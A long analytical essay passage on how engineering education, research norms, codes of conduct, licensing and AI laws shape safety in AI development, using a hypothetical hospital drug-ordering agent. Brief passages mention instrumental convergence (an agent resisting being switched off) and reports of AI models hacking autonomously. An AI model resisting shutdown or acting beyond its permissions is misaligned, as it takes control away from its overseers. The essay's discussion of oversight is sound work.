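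Philip Agre earned a PhD at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) describes how his training limited what he could think, and why his colleagues did not accept his criticism of the field.

He arrived at MIT knowing little besides mathematics and computers, and for years he could not find an original thesis topic. Whenever he explored a topic, such as how a program might learn a concept from examples, the field's methods led him to a solution others had already published. He got nowhere reading philosophy and sociology because he took every text as a description of a mechanism someone might build.

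Agre escaped this habit partly by writing down in detail what happened when he washed the dishes or took out the rubbish. AI researchers at the time mostly assumed that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. Agre came to think that the field should start from people's routine dealings with familiar surroundings. When he argued this to other researchers, they told him that everyone would believe him once he wrote programs that solved problems better than theirs. He often met an explicit rule that researchers could criticise other people's work only by showing that their own system performed better on the same problem.

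Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, did build such programs. One of them, Pengi, played a video game by improvising. Other researchers cited it widely, though Agre thinks this was partly because the US military had become interested in battlefield robots. He later realised that Pengi kept some of the assumptions he had wanted to escape, such as the assumption that it could view the whole scene from above.

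The rule he describes would exclude many safety objections. Suppose an engineer thinks a hospital's ordering agent should only draft orders for a pharmacist to release. She has no rival system with a higher score, and her version would handle fewer orders an hour. If her colleagues accept only benchmark results as arguments, they will reject her proposal without discussing the risk of overdoses.

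Agre advises critics to work out what trouble a mistaken assumption should cause in practice, and then look for it. The engineer could predict that an agent rewarded for short stays will discharge patients who soon come back, and then count readmissions, which would give her colleagues a measurement to argue about. The approach is much less useful for a rare and catastrophic failure, since she would have to wait for it to happen. According to a passage quoted by Northeastern University Library, this kind of work requires a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in critique.

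Agre's account is one person's memory of one laboratory, and it is mainly about theories of thinking, not safety. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains that Agre saw AI as a mathematical form of philosophy as well as a branch of engineering. The laboratory also tolerated his disagreement, though he had few ways to persuade anyone. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years as a graduate student, including many months he spent reading philosophy and literary theory.

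### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech tested whether engineering students become more or less concerned about the public during their degrees. She followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at four American institutions: MIT, Smith, Olin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students rated how important three things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

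| Importance to a successful career | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

Students also came to care less about improving society, helping people in need and similar aims. Their average rating for these aims fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth, on what Cech describes as a scale from 1 to 4.

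The ratings for careers started close to the maximum, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and even the lowest stayed above the middle of the scale. The pattern is still worrying for safety because students kept valuing ethical responsibility in general but lost interest in how people use machines. Engineers need to understand this to foresee errors such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0.

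Cech also asked students what their programmes emphasised. In the first year, they rated the emphasis on maths and science foundations at 3.73 out of 4, and on ethical or social issues at 2.81. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and a broad education tended to lose less of their concern. Cech calls this relationship causal, but her evidence is too weak to establish that. Her statistical models explain only about 4–6% of the variation in how much students' overall scores changed, and students who already cared about ethics may have been quicker to notice it in their courses. She also had no comparison group of history or biology students, who might lose some of their concern too.

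In a later article, Cech, in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), followed 326 students from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Concern did not return among those who took engineering jobs, according to a summary of the article. Cech attributes the decline to three beliefs in engineering culture:

- Engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work.
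- Social skills are separate from technical ones and worth less.
- People succeed through talent and effort, and fail for lack of them.

She told NSPE, the American society for professional engineers, that cold-hearted people were not the cause. An engineer who holds the first belief may care a lot about patients and still think late record-keeping is the ward's problem rather than a design fault.

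She found that students' beliefs hardly differed between the four institutions, even though the institutions differed in how strongly they emphasised social issues. Adding ethics to a university's mission statement may therefore change little, even if students who notice the emphasis keep more of their concern.

No one appears to have completed a replication of Cech's study. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, planned to ask engineering students at five California State campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. They chose these campuses because Cech's students were mostly white and from wealthier families. Their plan also has no comparison group outside engineering.

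*Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026) asked the three career questions of 1,675 first-year students at seven universities in the United States, the Netherlands and China. Students who had been taught ethics within another course rated all three items higher, while a general ethics or philosophy course made no significant difference. This fits the case for embedded ethics. But students were surveyed only once, so the study could not test for a decline or show that embedded ethics modules had raised anyone's ratings. American students also gave the highest ratings, and if they were more likely to have had such modules, nationality could explain part of the result.

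All these students were in engineering programmes, and computer science students might lose more concern or less.

### What influential papers value

Agre's colleagues wanted to see better performance, and machine learning researchers still did decades later. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers line by line and noted which qualities each paper presented as good. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19.

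"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance came up in 96% of the papers. Other common values were generalisation (working on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

Doctoral students learn to write papers largely by imitating successful ones. From these 100, they would learn that a paper needs a table of scores but doesn't have to explain what happens when the method fails. They would have little reason to spend a month investigating failures, since reviewers probably wouldn't ask about them.

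The count measures only what authors wrote, and they may have had worries they left out. Some of the common values also help with safety. A hospital needs a model that works on patients who were not in its training data, and quantitative results are better evidence of that than a vendor's assurance. A proof about an optimisation method may have no particular use to discuss. Still, many of the papers proposed methods for practical tasks, and 1% is very low even after allowing for pure theory.

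University research and company research are also hard to separate. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24% in the earlier period to 55% in the later one. Many students therefore learn from papers by people who work for companies that sell products, and these students may later work for the same companies.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

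NeurIPS tried to change this norm for its 2020 conference by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was abstract could write that the question did not apply. According to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them. It received about 9,500 submissions that year.

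Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the statements in 2021. Authors discussed subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that conferences need to give authors clear guidance and the right incentives.

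In 2020, the incentives discouraged authors from explaining frankly how a method could injure someone. Doing so might give a reviewer a reason to reject the paper, and two vague sentences about "possible misuse" were enough to meet the requirement.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist question about negative impacts. By 2025 the checklist had 16 questions, and the organisers rejected papers without a checklist before review. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. According to the guidance, authors should consider harm that could occur when the technology works correctly, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. Another question covers safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse.

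The first of those situations includes a dosing program that follows its specification and still overdoses patients with weak kidneys. Answering the question seriously is closer to hazard analysis than any AI topic that CS2023 requires.

Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason, though, and a good answer is unlikely to rescue a paper with weak results. The guidance also doesn't require someone who invents a faster general method for training neural networks to point out that it could help people make deepfakes. This is reasonable because such a method could contribute to almost anything, but it means that researchers who develop the most widely used methods may have the least to write about harm.

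The rule also has limited effect because most authors complete the checklist when they submit, after they have built the system and run the experiments. They can still warn readers or hold back a model, but they are unlikely to conclude that they should have built something else. A funder or supervisor who asked the same questions before the project began could change the design.

### What researchers want

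In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 68% said the field should give AI safety more priority. In a similar 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 47% had said so.

The two surveys defined AI safety differently. In the 2016 survey, it meant research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A company might want all of that just to sell a better product, so some of the 21-point rise could come from the change in wording.

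A newer survey suggests that opinion changed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, using essentially the 2016 definition.

| Survey | Definition of AI safety research | Want more priority for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mainly aimed at reducing risk | 47% |
| 2019 | Robust, trustworthy, does what operators intend | 68% |
| 2023 | Mainly aimed at reducing risk | 70% |

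The 2023 survey drew on more venues than the earlier ones, so the figures are still not strictly comparable.

These majorities are consistent with Birhane's finding. A researcher can want the field to do more about safety and still spend the year on benchmark scores, because scores get her papers accepted and help her find a job. If 70% of researchers are in this position, a majority could prefer a different norm while everyone follows the current one.

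Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review, in which an institution seriously discusses the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work. The survey took place before NeurIPS introduced its statement, so the idea of considering ethics before publication already had support when the organisers began requiring it.

### Whether familiarity changes minds

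*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer knew the ideas behind those concerns.

One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. A capable ordering agent that aims to shorten hospital stays and one that aims to cut the drug budget would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could pursue its goal afterwards.

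Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. In his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it.

Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case better teaching might reduce it. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

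Concern about AI could also lead people to learn its vocabulary, because those who already worry about it have more reason to read about it. The choice of participants may have strengthened the correlation. About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship programme in AI safety. In a group this small, ten people who know all the terms and are very concerned can produce a correlation even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else.

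Just over half the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, even though most were unfamiliar with the term for this idea.

Field directly tested whether reading a short text changes people's beliefs. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three texts warned about advanced technology, including Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants rated Russell's text most favourably, but none of the texts clearly changed what they believed.

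This doesn't show that teaching is useless. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for a semester in which students build a system and watch it fail. But the survey isn't evidence that teaching the concepts would make researchers more concerned, or that concerned researchers would build safer systems.

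### Seeing a danger without the power to stop it

Courses can help engineers notice a danger, but the engineers may have no power to act on it. David Gray Widder and colleagues studied this problem in *It's about power* (2023). They surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21, across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist.

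Many of these people had recognised a problem without a researcher's help but could not resolve it. Some could not risk their jobs because their position was insecure, and some worked in organisations that rewarded the opposite of what they wanted to do. Even relatively powerful engineers often failed. Widder and colleagues concluded that ethics programmes should help people identify problems and also build the collective power to deal with them.

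People whose whole job is ethics have similar trouble. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers who tried to get their companies to take ethics seriously. Companies put product launches first, and managers set goals using metrics that did not easily fit ethical work. Companies also reorganised teams so often that these workers kept losing the colleagues they had persuaded.

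A safety engineer at a company that sells ordering agents would have the same problem with metrics. If she insists that a pharmacist release each order, everyone can see that the launch is two weeks late, but nobody sees the overdoses that the check prevents. She could show some of them by counting the dangerous orders that the pharmacist stops. At the rates in the earlier example, there would be about 33 a year, which a manager can put on a chart. A safeguard against something that happens once in 20 years would produce an empty chart and look like a waste of money.

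Cech and Finelli, in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning about Ethical Issues?* (2022), cite other evidence of pressure from employers. In a study by Adams, 72.5% of engineers had witnessed or been part of an ethical dilemma at work, and nearly one in four found it hard to balance professional ethics with what their employer wanted. In a different survey, 7% said such a dilemma was the main reason they had left an earlier job. Many engineers think resisting is too risky, and most do not know what legal protection they would have if they reported a problem.

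Cech and Finelli also tested whether undergraduate training still makes a difference at work. They recruited 120 employed engineers through an online work platform and asked what they had learned as undergraduates about their responsibilities to the public. The engineers then imagined a supervisor falsifying data about a phone camera's design. In one version the data concerned toxic materials, and in another the camera's failure to recognise some skin tones.

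Engineers who remembered such training were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work. They were also less uncomfortable about reporting it, and fewer of them expected colleagues to lose respect for them. The study is evidence that training and willingness to report go together, but the training may not be the cause, because people who care about the public may be more likely to remember being taught about it. The study also doesn't show whether a trained engineer would report a real manager who decides her pay, since the supervisor was imaginary and reporting carried no risk.

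### Refusing together

Shared training could give engineers some of the power that Widder and colleagues found they lacked. Suppose ten engineers on a team each privately believe that an agent should not place drug orders by itself, but each would sign an objection only if she expected at least three others to sign. Nobody signs if they all think they are alone. But if they all learned as students that such a system needs an independent check, each has a reason to expect agreement, and all ten may sign. The training changes what each engineer expects of the others, even though their opinions of the agent stay the same. Similarly, building inspectors and nurses can refuse unsafe work more easily because they know what their colleagues would think of them if they agreed to it.

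Google's employees showed in 2018 that collective refusal can change what a company builds. More than 3,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it. But the department continued the project with other contractors.

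The petition is also hard to credit to anyone's education. Google's engineers had scarce skills and could have found other jobs quickly, while an engineer at a small supplier with one large customer has much less freedom to object. The petitioners were also objecting to a military use of AI. Gathering 3,000 signatures about a missing interlock may be harder, because the issue needs more explanation and divides people less neatly into supporters and opponents.

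Some researchers say they would do more than sign a petition. In the same survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The job applications that Abdalla and colleagues studied suggest that such action is easier to promise in a survey than to take.

Geller reported in October 2026 on recent cases of AI models hacking by themselves. Investigators could learn from these cases whether the engineers lacked training or power, but only if they ask whether anyone on the team foresaw the danger before the model ran. If nobody did, better training in hazard analysis might have helped. If someone warned a manager who went ahead anyway, another course for engineers would probably have made no difference, and the company should look at who has the authority to stop a test. An engineer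 might also have noticed the danger but assumed that it was the security team's job, which is the sort of norm that Cech thinks students learn during their degrees. Investigators cannot tell which of these happened from a description of what the model did, so that description is no evidence that the engineers' schooling was to blame.

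## Codes of conduct, licensing and legal duties

A manager can easily overrule an engineer whose only argument is her own judgment, but less easily if she can cite a rule that binds them both. Professions write such rules into codes of conduct. Legislators can go further by requiring a licence to practise or by placing duties on companies. In computing, the main code sets demanding standards but is weakly enforced, few people hold licences, and new AI laws mostly regulate companies.

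### What the ACM Code asks of engineers

The ACM's council adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018, the first update since 1992. The ACM wrote the code for everyone who works in computing, including students, but can enforce it only against members (ACM, 2018).

Under the Code, professionals should consider how a decision could affect everyone involved, and should undo or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally. They must report signs of risks that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, professionals may need to "blow the whistle", but they should first assess the situation carefully, because a mistaken report can also do damage.

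The ACM Code of Ethics section on evaluating systems calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people should reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or "it should not be deployed". Following this rule, a hospital would review its ordering agent after every model update and whenever a new ward starts using it. If the hospital can't carry out the reviews, it shouldn't use the agent. The code's security section advises that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. No required topic in the CS2023 guidelines states as directly that students may have to reject a design.

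Professionals should also work only within their competence. Before accepting a task, they should judge whether it is feasible and advisable, and whether they have the skills for it. A machine learning engineer who has never analysed a hazard should tell her employer, who can then give her time to learn, find someone else or drop the project. The rule depends on her recognising that she lacks this skill, which is difficult if none of her courses mentioned hazard analysis.

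The wording leaves a lot to judgment. Two engineers who agree that the ordering agent needs "frequent" reassessment could disagree about whether that means every week or every year. Under the Code, people should also follow generally accepted best practices, but few exist for developing AI agents. When society comes to depend on a system that has no standard of care, the Code makes it a duty to see that one is developed.

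### What happens to a member who breaks the Code

Anyone can complain to the ACM about a member, normally within 180 days. Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedure, the chair of its ethics committee decides whether to take up the complaint, and an inquiry should finish within about six months. Penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension and expulsion. A member who contests the result can have a hearing. If the full council hears the case, at least three-quarters of its members must vote for a penalty. ACM now has an appeals committee, and members must submit appeals within 30 days.

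A member expelled from the ACM can still write hospital software. Expulsion could hurt an academic who needs the ACM's journals and conferences, but the threat of it doesn't affect a programmer who never joined.

The procedure is also badly suited to fatal accidents. The ACM may decline or postpone a complaint that is the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation, and a death caused by an ordering agent would probably lead to both. The ACM also keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so other engineers, who could read a court judgment, rarely get to read a decision explaining what "extraordinary care" required in a particular case.

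### Whether reading the Code changes decisions

A code with weak penalties could still influence people who read it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, all with at least five years' experience.

Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a company. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and told them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 cases about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems, code quality and honesty to customers. Several cases were based on questions programmers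 had posted online. For each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

| Group | Saw the Code | Did not see it | Cases with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 34 | 0 of 11 |
| Professionals | 49 | 56 | 0 of 11 |

The result did not change when McNamara and colleagues left out the students who had barely looked at the material. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 49 and 56 professionals in the two groups, it would reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a single case. In the case about a responsibility to report, the groups differed by about 12 points, in the same direction for students and professionals. That difference could be due to chance, but a real effect of that size would matter.

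The study also compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics, so it doesn't show how people behave when nobody mentions ethics. Some of the professionals without the Code probably knew it already, since 39 of the 105 had heard that the ACM had one. The cases allowed only two actions, though an engineer at work could usually find a third, and they measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Several studies of other occupations found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code, while others found no effect.

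One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software to evade a test. So did 12 of the 44 students who did not mention the scandal afterwards, but none of the 19 who did. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code of conduct does. This would support teaching the Therac-25 accidents. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about honesty.

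### What a licence adds

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers (PEs). *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson wrote after leading an ACM task force on the question, describes the usual route to a license. Under a model law from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an applicant needs an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, four years of acceptable experience, a second exam, and recommendations from other licensed engineers.

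A licensed engineer must authorise a civil engineer's design documents for a bridge or road before they go to the state for approval, and she takes legal responsibility for them. The state can fine her or take away her licence if she works beyond her competence. If her employer wants to leave out an expensive support, she can refuse to sign, and any other licensed engineer the employer asks has the same reason to refuse.

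A developer who approves the release of a harmful drug-ordering agent might lose her job, and a patient's family might sue her company, but usually no licensing board can stop her from doing the same work elsewhere. According to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, US courts had consistently refused to allow malpractice suits against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. Leveson's later call to treat some unsafe development practices as malpractice would therefore have needed a change in the law or in how courts applied it.

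Many other engineers also work without a licence, though. Nearly every state exempts engineers from licensing if they work for a company in industry or for the federal government. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had a licence, the highest share in any field of engineering, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. An engineer who designs the circuits of an infusion pump for its manufacturer would typically not need one. Her work still has to satisfy medical-device regulators, but they approve the pump rather than its designer.

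### Texas, the ACM and the licensing exam

Texas has restricted the title of engineer since 1937. In June 1998 its licensing board voted to recognise software engineering as a specialty and asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an exam should cover. The ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

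Knight and Leveson's task force also unanimously opposed licensing, partly because of the existing system. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time away from computing. The exams had to be multiple choice to withstand legal challenges, and the task force doubted that such questions could test whether someone can make software safe. It also thought a typical three-year cycle for updating an exam was too slow.

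The task force's other objections would apply even to a better exam. Experts had not agreed on what a developer of safety-critical software must know. An exam set at minimal competence would do little for safety, while a much harder one would exclude people employers badly needed. Most people who wrote safety-critical software worked for companies and so would be exempt anyway. The task force also worried that malpractice suits might leave jurors and insurers to decide what counts as good engineering. That could stop engineers from using a safer but unfamiliar method, although insurers might also offer lower premiums to those who analyse hazards.

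Texas went ahead with licensing software engineers without the ACM. Applicants could skip both exams if they had at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, and passed a closer review. By May 2002 the state had 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the national exams, later approved a software engineering exam. Ten licensing boards had sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES first offered the exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it over five annual sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019.

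Other small specialties attracted more candidates. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 90 for architectural engineering and 317 for chemical engineering (NSPE 2018). Tim Miller, who ran the exams, explained that it is hard to get people to take one if licensing boards do not regulate the work. The low turnout shows that developers saw little value in a voluntary exam, but it is weak evidence about whether a compulsory one would improve safety.

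### The title of engineer in Canada

Canadian provinces restrict the title "engineer" more strictly than many US states do. The profession's regulator decides who may use the title and can act against people who use it without a licence. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002, but few had trained in computer science. A regulator with more expertise in civil engineering than in software can license the wrong people.

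In 2023 Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, asked a court to stop Getty Images and another technology company from using the title "software engineer". The court refused. According to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*, it held that technology workers who used the title were not practising engineering. APEGA (2023) appealed, but the province passed Bill 7, which exempts the title from its rules.

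Canada's engineering regulators had jointly opposed the bill, arguing in Engineers Canada's *Canada's engineering regulators united in opposition to Alberta's Bill 7* (2023) that it disregarded the expertise and ethical commitment people expect of an engineer. But a protected title mainly helps customers identify qualified people. A hospital that buys an ordering agent doesn't choose its programmers, and may never learn their job titles.

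The Alberta exemption covers only the job title. APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) states that anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence, and that companies providing engineering services need a permit. It is harder to decide which software work counts as engineering. If a regulator includes code that controls a pump but leaves out an agent that sets what the pump delivers, it will miss much of the danger.

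### Requiring a signature for an AI system

David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, argues that voluntary efforts cannot solve this. In *Software Engineering* (2021), he calls for laws that require the creators of certain kinds of software to be licensed, set up a licensing authority, and specify what licensed developers must be able to do. He points out that traditional professions also have "demand-side" laws, which reserve some products and services for licensed people. These laws create the demand that the American exam lacked.

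A demand-side law for AI might allow a hospital to use an ordering agent only if a licensed engineer had signed its safety case. Her signature would mean that she accepted the case for a particular use, such as ordering drugs on adult wards. Other developers at the company that built the agent would not need licences. This narrow rule would give the engineer some of the power that employees often lack when they object alone. She could tell a manager that she might lose her licence for signing, and the manager could not ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead.

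The objections from 2002 still matter, but some are stronger than others when only one person has to sign.

AI safety has no settled body of knowledge for a licensing exam to cover. An examiner could test hazard analysis, independent safeguards and safety cases now, because engineers have used them for decades, but nobody could write a comparable exam on how to guarantee that a large model pursues the intended goal. The ACM's council feared that the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, which the field did not know enough to promise. One reply is that a competent engineer would refuse to sign off a system if the evidence for its safety were missing. But if she has to refuse every capable agent, legislators will come under pressure to weaken the sign-off rule, and companies will look for someone more willing to sign. The rule would work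 only if the licensing authority disciplined engineers who signed without good evidence.

**Licensing for large teams.** Knight and Leveson asked whether a licensing law would have to cover everyone from testers to project managers. For AI, the list could also include the people who label training data and those who write prompts. Civil engineering, as they describe it, offers a partial answer, because one licensed engineer can authorise a design that hundreds worked on. She relies on tests and colleagues' work instead of checking every bolt herself, and decides whether they are good enough. This is harder for an ordering agent built on another company's model. If that company will not disclose how it trained the model, she can sign only if the surrounding safeguards keep patients safe when the model behaves badly.

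**Barriers to entry.** Many good programmers have no computing degree. Under the NSPE's model law, someone who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026 and then works for four years could not get a licence before 2034. Licensing only signatories would leave most jobs open, and a state could admit experienced people by another route, as Texas did. It would need a different measure of experience than Texas used, though, because nobody has spent 12 years building agents on large language models. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to hire a signatory. Knight and Leveson reported annual fees of $80 to $200 a state. At those rates, an engineer licensed in all 50 states would pay $4,000 to $10,000 a year.

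One objection to licensing developers is that work could move abroad. Opponents in Texas warned that companies would leave the state, but by 2002 an adviser to its licensing board knew of no evidence that any had. This is weak evidence because most developers in Texas could keep working without a licence. A stricter law could avoid the problem by applying wherever people use a system. For example, a hospital in Ohio would need a signed safety case whether the developers worked in Ohio or India. Such a law could not prevent harm during a developer's own tests before anyone buys the system, or stop people from downloading a model anonymously.

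A general PE licence would be a poor way to choose signatories. In most states it does not name a specialty, and engineers judge their own competence. A bridge engineer could therefore sign for an ordering agent if she wrongly believed she understood it. Legislators would need to create a separate qualification. They would also have to remove the exemption for company employees, or the rule would miss most of the people who build AI.

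### What an engineer could sign after a proof

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era*, the white paper from the 2025–26 workshops at the National University of Singapore, suggests another way to make a signature meaningful. Sign-off on AI-written code could rest on formal verification instead of a person's review. The proposal does not include a licensing scheme.

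This could work well for the separate program that checks the ordering agent's requests. Developers could prove that it never releases an order above the maximum dose for the patient's recorded weight and kidney function. An AI model could write that program, and the signatory would not have to read every line or trust the model, because the proof applies to the finished code. A fixed dosing table and the software limit in an infusion pump are also good candidates. In each case, people can state precisely what the program must do.

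The signatory would still have to decide whether the specification is right. She would need to know that the maximum doses are correct for this hospital, the recorded weights are accurate enough, and the agent cannot send an order that bypasses the checking program. A pharmacist may be better placed than a programmer to judge some of this. With the proof, she doesn't have to search for coding errors and can spend more time on the kinds of omission that Leveson blames for most accidents involving software.

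Developers cannot fully specify the agent's choice of drug, a chatbot's answers or a model's prediction of who will fall ill, so a proof could not cover them. For these parts of a system, an engineer could sign only for test results under stated conditions. For example, she might sign for the agent only if the checking program is in place.

### Duties that laws place on companies

Legislators have so far mostly regulated organisations that make or use AI. Their laws can create jobs for people who understand safety, even though those laws do not require anyone to hold a particular degree.

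| Law | Whom or what it regulates | Standard of education |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI literacy (as adopted in 2024) | Organisations that supply or use AI | "Sufficient" literacy, with no set course or exam |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | High-risk systems and the organisations that use them | "Necessary competence, training and authority", with no set qualification |
| California's SB 53, protected reporting | Developers of the largest AI models | None |

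Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their training and the setting. A hospital could meet this duty with a short course for nurses and a longer one for the pharmacists who check an AI agent's orders. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with a softer one, under which the Commission and national governments would encourage such training. A hospital therefore has to check which wording is in force before it plans its courses.

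The rules on human oversight are more specific, but they are part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters as much as training, because a pharmacist who understands the agent perfectly still cannot protect patients if she needs a manager's permission to block an order.

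Audit laws can also create work for safety specialists, because a company that must commission an outside review needs someone able to do it. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register in which AI auditors would enrol before carrying out certain audits, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register regulates the auditors themselves, so it is closer to licensing than the EU's rules are. Enrolment would identify auditors, but it would not show that they were competent unless the state also tested applicants.

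Laws that protect employees who report dangers help people already in the job act on their judgment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, provided their work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The biggest developers must also offer a way to report anonymously. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

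These protections are narrower than the duty in the ACM Code to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer at a small company might discover that its ordering agent is likely to overdose one patient a month. She would have a duty under the Code to report this, but SB 53 would not protect her. General whistleblower laws might, if she could show that she reasonably suspected the company of breaking the law. She would therefore need to find out which rules apply to the agent, preferably before reporting the risk.
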